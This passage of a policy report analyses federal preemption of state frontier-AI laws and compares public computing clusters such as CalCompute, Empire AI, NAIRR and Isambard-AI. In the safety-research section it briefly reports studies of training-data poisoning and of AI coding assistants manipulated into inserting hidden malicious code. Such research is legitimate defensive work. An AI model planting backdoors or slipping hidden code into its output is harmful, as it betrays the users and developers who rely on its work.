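California's attorney general could no longer use SB 53 to make Calder publish its risk summary. He could still sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, because the Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance apply to every kind of business. SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably remain in force too, since they fall outside the three areas.

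The clause does not mention bans on releasing dangerous models. On a literal reading, a state could not ask a developer for a safety report but could impose a far heavier burden, a release ban like the one in SB 1047. The developer would then argue that the ban conflicted with another part of the bill, which lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer might well win, because Congress would have set its own conditions for stopping a model.

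In some ways the federal duties are stronger than the states'. Loss of control of a frontier model would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt, so developers would have to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face. Penalties could reach $1 million a day for each violation, and state attorneys general could sue for them.

But the bill would also open two gaps, the first of which is in timing. Section 9 has no delayed start, while developers would have a year from enactment to publish a federal safety framework. For up to twelve months, there might be no framework that either a state or the federal government could enforce. Congress should keep the state laws in force until the federal duties begin.

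The other gap concerns smaller models. The federal duties apply only above 10^26 operations, but the ban on state rules covers catastrophic risk from any AI model. A state therefore could not extend its reporting rules to an efficient model below that threshold, such as one distilled from a larger model. Federal officials could not extend the federal duties to it either, because the bill lets them raise the threshold but not lower it.

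#### The Illinois audit under the bill

The bill would replace the Illinois audit with a very similar federal one. Every year, a large developer would have to hire a competent and financially independent auditor to check whether it had followed its framework. The largest companies, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also need a federally licensed body to judge whether their safeguards were adequate, which Illinois does not require.

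The two audits would not cover exactly the same developers. The Illinois test is revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The federal test for a large developer is more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous three years. A developer that earned $600 million last year but spent $800 million on AI over three years would need an audit under Illinois law but not under the federal bill.

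| Version | Effect on the Illinois audit | Federal audit |
|---|---|---|
| No federal law | Begins on 1 January 2028 | None |
| June draft | Probably suspended for three years | Every six months, on compliance and adequacy; expires after three years |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced | Probably blocked, with no end date | Yearly on compliance; continuing review of adequacy for the largest developers |
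| Trahan's November outline | Survives if it is more protective than the federal rule | Full text not published by 29 November |

### Floor preemption and the new Congress

On 19 November Trahan published an outline that switched the bill to "floor preemption". Broadband Breakfast reported that states could keep laws that protect the public more than the federal act does, but the act would override weaker ones. She was also planning wider incident reporting, and disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

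A federal floor would suit states that want to experiment, but it needs a way to decide which law is more protective. This can be difficult, as with the Illinois audit. Illinois would cover some developers that the federal audit missed, while the July version of the federal bill would have auditors judge the largest developers' safeguards as well as their compliance. Illinois might lose its audit if a court compared the two laws as a whole, but could at least keep auditing the developers that federal law left out if the court compared them duty by duty.

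Federal privacy law already includes two ways to decide whether a state law is stricter than the federal one. The medical privacy rules define "more stringent" and require comparing individual provisions. The financial privacy law lets an agency decide whether a state law gives greater protection. For frontier AI, comparing individual duties would be better, because it would not leave the decision to an administration that may want to eliminate the state laws.

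Developers object that a federal floor lets states keep adding different rules. Matt Schruers, who leads the trade association CCIA, told a panel on 1 December that the real question was whether the country had "a harmonized national approach or not". Butler answered that Congress should match the strongest state protections, and that ordinary preemption could then settle any direct conflicts. This would considerably reduce the differences between state rules, because a state has little reason to write its own audit law if the federal one is just as good.

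According to Keith, Fiefia told the same panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI" and said the FRONTIER Act included a three-year freeze. The July bill contains no time limit, so its preemption would last until Congress repealed it.

The November elections gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, which improves the prospects for a federal floor. But most bills need 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, so Trahan would need at least four Republicans. Trump has asked for a single national standard, which a floor would not create, and he could veto the bill. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and about 290 representatives.

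Neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive federal law within a year. Democrats won control of six more state governments and will hold 30 governorships, so more states could pass frontier laws before Congress decides what they may do.

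## How California and New York provide public computing power

The federal preemption bills deal with the duties that states place on AI developers. They would probably not affect state programs that give researchers computers powerful enough to train and study AI models. New York's Empire AI has run such computers since October 2024. California's SB 53 ordered a plan for a similar system, CalCompute, but by May 2026 the legislature had provided no money to write the plan.

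### Why researchers need a computing cluster

A computing cluster is a group of computers, called nodes, that work together on the same problem. In an AI cluster, a node often contains eight graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. Very fast cables connect the nodes because the chips have to exchange results constantly while they train a model. If the same chips were spread across a hundred offices, they would spend most of their time waiting for data.

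Researchers need many chips partly because large models don't fit in one chip's memory. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and an Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a researcher needs at least two chips just to run the model. Common training methods need about 16 bytes per parameter, because the chips must also store the information they use to adjust the parameters. That comes to 1,120 gigabytes, or at least 14 chips.

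The other reason is time. Training a fairly small model, with 7 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, takes about 4.2 × 10^22 operations by the rule of thumb for training compute. One H100 would need more than three years to do this, while a hundred could finish in about 12 days.

Studying a finished model usually takes less computing than training one, but it can still require a cluster. To find out which internal calculations lead a model to give false answers, for example, a safety researcher has to record those calculations as the model runs, change some of them, and repeat this for thousands of questions. An ordinary chatbot service returns only the answer, so she needs a copy of the model's weights and machines she controls. Chris Lupo, who directs applied computing at California Polytechnic State University in San Luis Obispo, pointed out in CalMatters' *Why California’s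 universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026) that this also prevents an outside company from changing the model halfway through an experiment.

### What SB 53 requires for CalCompute

California's legislators first proposed CalCompute in SB 1047, which called for a plan by 1 January 2026. After that bill was vetoed, Senator Wiener included CalCompute in SB 53. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025) contains the text of SB 53 from before legislators added the main duties on developers.

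SB 53 does not itself create a cluster. It sets up a consortium of 14 unpaid members inside the state's Government Operations Agency and gives it the job of designing one. Three authorities appoint the members:

- The Secretary of Government Operations appoints eight, of whom four represent universities, other research institutions and national laboratories, and four are experts in technology and AI.
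- The Speaker of the Assembly appoints three representatives of labour organisations whose members AI affects.
- The Senate Rules Committee appoints three people from groups such as ethicists and consumer advocates.

The agency must send the consortium's plan to the legislature by 1 January 2027, and the consortium then dissolves. The plan must survey the computing that exists in California, estimate the cost of building and maintaining CalCompute, and suggest possible funding sources. It must also recommend who should govern the cluster, how to choose users and projects, and how to use the state's existing public employees. If the consortium wants to work with technology companies, it must describe the proposed contracts in detail.

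Legislators decided in advance that CalCompute must include a "fully owned and hosted cloud platform" and staff to run it and help people use it. The consortium must make reasonable efforts to place CalCompute within the University of California "to the extent possible", which allows another host if the university proves unsuitable. The university may accept private donations for the project if it becomes the host.

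These provisions take effect only once the legislature appropriates money for them, according to the text published by the California Legislature. In May 2026 the UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the project, wrote that legislators had not yet done so. The consortium could not form without the money, but the coalition was already nominating candidates for its seats. In August, a state register, *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, showed no completed plan.

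Unless the legislature has provided money since May, nobody has a legal duty to deliver the plan in January. Even if the June state budget included that money, the consortium would have had about six months to appoint its members, survey the state's computing and estimate the cost of a cluster.

A private nonprofit has also taken the name CalCompute and is raising money to write its own framework report for the legislature. It acknowledges that it is not a government agency, and SB 53 assigns the official plan to the state consortium.

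California's public universities have started to share computing without waiting for CalCompute. About 20 community college districts and university campuses have access to AI computing through a shared fibre network, according to CalMatters. The network's largest data centre is at the University of California, San Diego. The community college system has asked the state for $21 million next year to develop its own AI network, separate from the appropriation CalCompute needs.

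### How New York built Empire AI

Governor Hochul launched Empire AI in 2024, more than a year before she signed the RAISE Act. Empire AI's *Who We Are* lists ten members. Seven of them are Cornell, Columbia, the Flatiron Institute, New York University, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute (RPI) and two public university systems, the State University of New York (SUNY) and the City University of New York. The other three joined in 2025: Mount Sinai's Icahn School of Medicine, Rochester Institute of Technology and the University of Rochester.

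New York first committed $275 million, according to the business newspaper CNYBJ. In 2025 Hochul proposed another $90 million in capital funding, alongside $50 million from the new members and $25 million from SUNY over ten years, according to Rochester Beacon's *UR, RIT join artificial intelligence consortium* (2025). CNYBJ later put the total at more than $500 million in public and private money, including up to $340 million in state capital. The private donors include the Simons Foundation, whose gift paid for the first machine.

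The consortium is building its system at the University at Buffalo in three stages, called Alpha, Beta and Gamma. The table's chip counts come from *Empire AI*, Columbia University's guide for its researchers.

| Stage | Began operating | Main AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha, as first installed | October 2024 | 104 Nvidia H100 |
| Alpha, after expansion | Autumn 2025 | 144 Nvidia H100 and 48 Nvidia H200 |
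| Beta | August 2026 | 288 Nvidia B200 |

Beta cost $40 million. SUNY says it has 11 times Alpha's capacity for training models and 40 times Alpha's capacity for running them. Beta also has 60 nodes without GPUs, which researchers can use to prepare data and do ordinary scientific computing.

Gamma will have a permanent 46,000-square-foot building on the university's North Campus. Hochul broke ground on 19 November 2026, and the consortium expects to open it in late summer 2028, according to UBNow's *Breaking ground on Empire AI's permanent home* (2026). The consortium once expected to finish its permanent centre in 2026, according to Empire AI's *Press Releases*. In December 2025, HR&Advisors' *Empire AI Impact Analysis* (2025) still described all three stages as taking place between 2024 and 2027.

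Even Beta is far too small to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. Alpha's 192 chips can do roughly 7.7 × 10^16 useful operations a second. If Beta really has 11 times that capacity, it would need almost four years of continuous running to reach 10^26 operations. The RAISE Act's exemption for Empire AI therefore makes little practical difference for now.

New York also has a smaller public machine. In October 2024, Hochul unveiled a $16.5 million AI supercomputer at the University at Albany, which SUNY campuses can use, according to WGY's *New York Governor Unveils $16.5M AI Supercomputer at UAlbany* (2024).

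#### How researchers get time on the machines

Researchers apply through their own institutions, which have different eligibility rules. At Columbia, only people with a full-time appointment that allows them to lead research projects may submit a proposal. The University at Albany opens Beta to faculty, staff, postdoctoral researchers and students if the project fits Empire AI's mission of responsible research for the public good, according to the university's *Empire AI Beta*.

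Empire AI measures computing time in service units. An hour on one Alpha chip uses one unit, and an hour on one Beta chip uses two. Together the machines provide 6.3 million units a year. Each institution's share is 700,000 units, enough to run about 40 Beta chips continuously for a year. The total is enough for nine shares, which matches Columbia's count of nine members but not Empire AI's list of ten.

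Columbia gives each approved project up to 2,000 units at first, enough to run eight Beta chips for about five days. Training the 7-billion-parameter model on Alpha would take roughly 29,000 units, so its developer would have to request more. The university reviews such requests case by case.

Projects that use up their units can continue in a free queue, but other users' jobs can interrupt theirs at any time. Researchers in a hurry can get priority at double the usual rate.

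Empire AI is also not yet certified to hold patients' health records or other sensitive data, which restricts medical researchers. Columbia expects part of Beta to be ready for such data by late 2026 or early 2027.

Use of Empire AI has grown. It reported more than 250 researchers and 85 projects when it announced plans for Beta, and later counted more than 130 projects on Alpha. When Beta opened, over 300 projects were waiting to use it.

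### The main design choices

#### Owning machines or renting them

A state can buy a cluster or pay a cloud company for time on one. Empire AI buys its machines, and SB 53 requires CalCompute to own its platform. Renting can work through computing credits, which are prepaid vouchers that researchers spend on a supplier's servers. National Compute, a new company, planned to donate $100 million in credits to the Genesis Mission, a federal science programme, according to Antena 3's *O companie nouă donează Casei Albe 100 de milioane de dolari*.

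Renting suits a climate laboratory that needs 500 chips for one week a year, because its own chips would sit idle for the other 51 weeks. A state has a better reason to buy chips if hundreds of laboratories can share them.

The California State University system has contracts with OpenAI worth roughly $56 million through 2029, according to CalMatters. Such a contract can give students and staff access to a finished AI product, such as a capable chatbot, but researchers who want to train a model or examine its weights still need a computing cluster.

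#### Free or paid use

Empire AI prices a service unit at 50 cents, and Columbia pays half. A project that uses 2,000 units costs the researcher $500 and the university $500. Even a small charge discourages people from reserving chips they don't need. But if users paid full price for every available unit, the fees would bring in only $3.15 million a year. They would take nearly 13 years to cover Beta's purchase price, not counting electricity or staff, so the cluster depends heavily on subsidy.

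SB 53 does not specify whether CalCompute should charge users. Free access would help students and small colleges most, but the operators would then need another way to ration computing time, such as a panel that judges applications.

#### Academics only or start-ups too

Empire AI serves academic researchers. A Columbia professor who wants to train a model to predict floods can apply to use it through her university, but under Columbia's rules, a company she founds to sell the forecasts cannot apply in its own name.

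California may admit a wider group. Under SB 53, the consortium is to expand access to computing and recommend who should qualify. According to the UC CalCompute Coalition, legislators meant the earlier version in SB 1047 to serve start-ups and community groups as well as researchers. If CalCompute admits companies, the consortium will have to decide whether a start-up with wealthy investors should get the same terms as a university laboratory.

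#### Priority for safety research

Neither state has clearly put safety research first. A California State Assembly analysis described CalCompute's purpose as supporting "AI research and safety testing", but SB 53 calls only for a cluster that advances "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable" AI. Both a project to improve crop forecasts and a test for deceptive AI behaviour could meet that description.

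Researchers in New York can use Empire AI to study the dangers of AI, but Columbia's rules do not give this work a separate share of computing time or a faster queue. A team testing whether a model can help make a pathogen would have to pay for priority, as other users do.

The new Center for AI Responsibility and Research at SUNY's Binghamton University may increase the amount of safety work. It will use Empire AI's computers to study the safety, security and transparency of AI models, according to News 12's *New York launches first-in-the-nation AI research institute to test powerful systems* (2026). It has $25 million from SUNY and a $30 million gift from donors led by Tom Secunda, who also chairs Empire AI's board, according to *Independent AI Research Center Coming to SUNY Binghamton* from the New York Governor's Office.

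### Whether access depends on the developer duties

Public computing and the duties on frontier developers are legally separate. SB 53 puts CalCompute in the Government Code and the developers' safety duties in the Business and Professions Code, and it does not make access to CalCompute depend on compliance with those duties. Calder, the imaginary developer, would not earn time on CalCompute by publishing an excellent safety framework, and SB 53 would not disqualify it from applying if it broke that framework and paid a penalty. The consortium could still recommend making compliance a condition of access, because its plan must include a process for choosing users.

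Empire AI allocates computing time through its member institutions, and researchers do not need a safety framework under the RAISE Act to apply. Under their published rules, Columbia and Albany decide who is eligible based on the person's position and project, and neither university asks whether an AI company has met its duties to the state.

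## Whether public computing clusters achieve their aims

Supporters of public computing clusters expect them to let academics do research they cannot afford now, help new companies get started, allow independent researchers to study AI safety, and make the public less dependent on a few technology firms. CalCompute does not exist yet and Empire AI opened its main machine only in August 2026, so most of the evidence comes from two national programmes.

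The US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024. The pilot gives researchers time on computers that government agencies and companies provide. The UK's AI Research Resource opened in July 2025 with two public supercomputers, the larger of which is Isambard-AI in Bristol. Both programmes have helped academics, but there is much less evidence for the other three benefits.

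### Academic research

Most academics who study AI have very few chips. The typical respondent to a survey in *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) could use four GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Some respondents came from Twitter and Slack, so the sample was not random. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023) covered researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, and found that 62% of the 229 people who answered had fewer than eight GPUs. Fifteen people had access to 86% of the GPUs in the survey, although colleagues who shared a cluster may have counted the same chips.

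Companies have far more computing power than academics. Industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), and Epoch AI identified none from academia. Supporters of public clusters think the public loses out when academics cannot take part. Marketplace (2025) noted that the internet, GPS and magnetic resonance imaging came out of publicly funded academic research.

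Critics can reply that more chips do not reliably produce better research. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, examined 13,921 papers from three leading NLP conferences. Among the papers that reported their hardware, the top 20% by computing power accounted for 84% to 90% of all computing power each year from 2020 to 2023, but only 27% to 32% of citations. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a rise of 3.5 percentage points in a paper's citation ranking. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, likewise found that computing power was associated with more citations but did not guarantee them.

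Neither study can show cause and effect, because teams with more chips may also have better-known researchers. Both also leave out projects that researchers never started because they lacked chips, which are the ones a public cluster should make possible.

Still, the results suggest that a state should spread computing time widely instead of giving most of it to a few large projects. The median 2025 paper that Chen and colleagues could measure used hardware equivalent to four Nvidia A100s, which are chips from 2020. A few dozen newer chips would be a big improvement for a team with that much hardware.

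#### Use and results

The programmes publish many figures on use but few on results. The table draws on NSF's September 2026 announcement about NAIRR, its earlier *NAIRR at 2 years*, the University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs*, and *Governor Hochul Announces Empire AI Beta Fully Online* (2026), from Governor Hochul's office.

| Programme | Use | Results |
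|---|---|---|
| NAIRR pilot | More than 800 projects by September 2026 | Selected examples, including a new kind of attack on AI coding assistants |
| Isambard-AI | About 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users in its first year | Selected examples, including language models for Welsh and Cornish |
| Empire AI | More than 130 projects on Alpha, and over 300 waiting for Beta when it opened | No figures in the announcement |

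The number of projects or users measures demand for the clusters, not whether the work succeeded. The examples do describe outcomes, but the programmes chose them and had reason to pick the best. NVIDIA describes a NAIRR project at Boston University that cut the time needed to write a report on infectious disease from several hours to about two minutes. That is a useful result if it holds up, but NVIDIA sells the chips and has an interest in reporting success.

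Demand for Isambard-AI has exceeded supply in every round of applications. Its chip count stayed at about 5,448 from July 2025 to April 2026, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The government plans to expand the UK programme twentyfold by 2030. But free computing will nearly always attract more applicants than it can serve, so excess demand is weak evidence that a larger machine would be worth its cost.

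NSF (2025) planned to evaluate the NAIRR pilot in a single subject area, such as trustworthy AI or human health, using methods such as interviews and descriptive statistics. It does not appear to have published any findings. Even a careful evaluation using these methods could not show what the same researchers would have achieved without NAIRR.

### How a state cluster compares with a private one

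Critics are right that states cannot match private spending. Empire AI's Beta has 288 GPUs, while Marketplace reported that Meta, Microsoft and xAI have amassed hundreds of thousands or even millions.

Each of Beta's chips, the Nvidia B200, has a peak speed of about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so a training run might achieve 40% of that, or 10^15 operations a second. The time Beta would need to reach the states' threshold of 10^26 operations is then:

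288 chips × 10^15 = 2.88 × 10^17 operations a second

10^26 ÷ (2.88 × 10^17) ≈ 3.5 × 10^8 seconds, or about 11 years

The chip counts do not support the 11-fold gain over Alpha that Governor Hochul's office claims, which would imply just under four years. At the same precision, Beta is about seven times as fast as Alpha was with 104 chips, and less than four times as fast as Alpha after its expansion. The University at Albany's figure of "up to 7x" for training is more plausible. Less precise arithmetic would speed up Beta, but it would also speed up a private cluster.

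The next table shows the same calculation for three other clusters, again at 40% of peak speed. The Abu Dhabi site's speed comes from a list by Epoch AI.

| Cluster | AI chips | Useful operations a second | Time to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empire AI Beta | 288 | 2.9 × 10^17 | 11 years |
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | 2.2 × 10^18 | 17 months |
| xAI's Colossus, as it was in 2025 | About 200,000 | 8 × 10^19 | 2 weeks |
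| Planned one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi | Not given | 10^21 | 28 hours |

The gap between public and private computing power will probably grow. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* reports that the computing power developers use to train notable models has doubled roughly every five months. At that rate, the UK's planned twentyfold expansion would match less than two years of growth.

#### Why this does not make the cluster useless

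Few academics need to train a frontier model, and most of their work with such models takes far less computing than training. Suppose a team wants to test an open-weight model with 400 billion active parameters on 10,000 questions, with answers of 2,000 tokens each. At two operations per parameter for each token, the test takes 1.6 × 10^19 operations. Chips usually generate text much less efficiently than they train, but Beta would finish in about ten minutes even at a tenth of its training speed.

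The University at Albany describes Beta as capable of training models with a trillion parameters. Such a model would fit in Beta's memory, but training it from scratch on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, would take about 13 years. Fine-tuning an existing model of that size on a billion tokens would take about six hours. A state cluster is therefore well suited to testing models, adapting them and studying how they work inside. In the survey for *$100K or 100 Days*, 57% of respondents used GPUs to analyse models.

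### Independent safety research

The best example of safety research on a public cluster is a UK study of data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful documents in a model's training data. The government's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute used Isambard-AI for the study. They found that a few hundred documents were enough to compromise a model, far fewer than they expected, according to the University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer*.

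That finding is relevant to every frontier developer, but the largest model in the study had only 13 billion parameters. By the same rule of thumb, training a model of that size takes about 2 × 10^22 operations, which Beta could do in less than a day. The study required training many models, but a state cluster could still have run it.

NAIRR has supported similar work. Researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette used it to show that an attacker could make AI coding assistants insert hidden malicious code while their output looked normal. Northeastern University is using NAIRR to build a service that lets other researchers examine the internal calculations of large language models, according to NSF.

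The main limit on independent safety research is access to models. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), the report of an NSF workshop, noted that researchers can pay to send questions to a company's best models but cannot obtain the models themselves. A team in Buffalo could use Beta to examine an open-weight model in detail, but even with more chips it could not check how OpenAI's unreleased prototype behaved before the attack on Hugging Face.

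The data-poisoning study was also not fully independent of the industry, because Anthropic took part in it. Such collaboration can be valuable, since the company knows a lot about training models, but it cannot replace research that a developer might prefer not to see.

A public cluster can help researchers find general weaknesses in AI systems, but it does little to help them verify a particular developer's claims. A cluster alone will mostly produce research on models that companies have already chosen to publish. States that want independent checks should also give researchers legal protection and a right of access to the models that matter most.

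### New companies

Empire AI does little for new companies directly. Its researchers can request accounts for their students and for colleagues at member institutions, but outside collaborators may not use the machines, according to the University at Buffalo's *Empire AI Cluster Information*.

The UK goes much further. Start-ups funded by its £500 million Sovereign AI fund can get up to a million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. Renting a million hours at $2 an hour would cost $2 million. ELIXIR-UK's *Access compute resource for AI x engineering biology research* describes another scheme, open to companies and universities, that offers up to 1.4 million hours per project. Isambard-AI's chips provide about 48 million hours a year, so 34 awards of that size would use nearly all of a year's capacity.

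Help on this scale could be decisive for a small company. But there seems to be no published comparison of companies that received computing time with similar ones that did not. Competitive funds give awards to promising companies, and private investors might have paid for those companies' chips anyway. If so, the public would have saved the investors money without creating a new company.

CalCompute would face the same difficulty if it admitted start-ups. California already has more AI investors than any other state, so the consortium should favour companies that investors tend to overlook, such as one that makes software for small public hospitals.

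### Dependence on a few firms

This is the weakest of the four claims. The World Bank says one or a few firms monopolise key points in the supply of computing. Empire AI and Isambard-AI both run on Nvidia chips, so the state still depends on the dominant supplier and pays it large sums. The University of Bristol values Isambard-AI's chips at about £25,000 each. At that price, its 5,448 chips would cost £136 million, about 60% of the £225 million the government spent on the facility.

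The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, warned that public computing may simply subsidise the dominant companies and that it "cannot on its own contribute to digital or AI sovereignty". It recommended protecting public plans from industry lobbying and considering conditions on users' access. A state could, for example, require users to publish their software and make it run on chips from more than one manufacturer. The UK has taken a small step in this direction by equipping its second cluster, Dawn, with 1,024 Intel chips.

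A public cluster does reduce some kinds of dependence. Simon McIntosh-Smith, who directs the centre that runs Isambard-AI, worries that companies could cut off other countries' access to commercial AI models without warning. A university that runs an open-weight model on a public machine can keep using it even if every AI company changes its prices or terms. This protection lasts until the chips wear out and the state has to buy more from much the same suppliers.

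NAIRR offers less protection because it relies on companies for much of what it provides. Microsoft and Nvidia donate cloud credits and other resources, as Lawfare noted, and they could stop. Researchers who use donated credits may also learn to work with the donors' products and find it harder to switch to others.

### Whether renting would be cheaper

The remaining objections concern cost. Lockwood (2024), who works in AI infrastructure, complained in *A critique of the call for public AI* that many proposals for public AI contained ideas six months out of date, which he called "an eternity in the AI industry". The Balanced Economy Project, a campaign group, claims in *Licensed to Loot*, its attack on the data centre boom, that the hardware becomes obsolete in three years.

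Academics use chips for much longer than three years, although that lifespan may be right for a company racing to train the most capable model. Chen and colleagues found that the A100 was still the most common chip in NLP papers in 2025, five years after Nvidia introduced it. An old chip can still run tests and train small models, but it uses more electricity than a new one for the same work.

Whether a state should buy or rent depends largely on how long the machine stays useful. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, Beta's $40 million price would pay for 20 million hours. One of Beta's chips does the work of about two and a half H100s, so Beta would need roughly 3.2 years to do the same amount of work if it ran continuously, or about 4.5 years if it were busy 70% of the time.

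This comparison leaves out Beta's electricity and staff, which add to the cost of owning it, as well as its large storage system and nodes without GPUs, which make owning it more attractive. Renting would probably be cheaper if Beta lasted only three years, but buying looks reasonable if hundreds of projects keep it busy for six years.

Donated credits cost taxpayers even less. The cloud company Voltage Park gave NAIRR a million H100-hours, according to its *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025). That equals about 58 days of Beta's full capacity. But a donation can end after a year or two, and doctoral students need computing access until they finish their theses.

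California could rent computing time for two years, record how much researchers use and what kind of chips they need, and then buy a machine for the steady part of the demand. SB 53 requires CalCompute to own its platform, but legislators could still pay for computing credits in the meantime.

New York should avoid choosing chips for Gamma too early, because a machine the consortium orders now could be well behind the best available when the building opens in 2028.

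### How to tell whether a cluster is worth its cost

Awards of computing time help researchers only if they can use them. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) examined ten programmes that give academics access to AI models or computing, including NAIRR, and found that seven reported no measure of use or outcomes. She also described her own experience at a US university whose policy required her to get approval even for free AI tools. Eighteen days after she requested approval for 25 accounts that a company had awarded her team, she had received only an automated ticket.

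One case cannot show how common such delays are, and most of the ten programmes came from AI companies rather than governments. But the measures Lavinda proposes would suit a state cluster well. They include the share of awards that researchers use, how long they take to start, and whether they continue. OpenMined's *Two Years In*, an account by one of NAIRR's partners, adds that researchers need training and continuing support as well as a list of resources.

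A state also needs to measure results, and the right measure depends on the aim.

| Aim | What to measure | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Academic research | Papers, data and software that other people are using three years later | Similar projects that did not get computing time |
| New companies | Survival, sales and private investment | Companies that narrowly missed an award |
| Safety research | Flaws that developers fixed, and findings that other teams reproduced | The same money spent on access to closed models |
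| Less dependence | The share of spending that goes to the largest supplier, and the cost of switching | The same money spent on cloud credits |

Columbia University asks researchers to cite a particular article when they publish work that used the Empire AI cluster, so that the consortium can track their papers automatically. A count of papers is a better measure than a count of users, but it doesn't show which work would have happened without Empire AI.

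The consortium should publish the full cost of each chip-hour that researchers use, including electricity, staff and idle time. Legislators could then compare that cost with the market price of renting a similar chip for an hour.

A partial lottery would be the best way to find out what difference the cluster makes. If Empire AI received 300 good applications and had room for 200, it could accept the strongest 100, reject the weakest 50, and choose 100 of the remaining 150 at random. After three years, it could compare the results of the 100 winners with those of the 50 that lost. A single round might reveal only a large difference, so the consortium would need to combine results from several. The lottery would have few drawbacks, because the consortium has to turn away 100 projects in any case.
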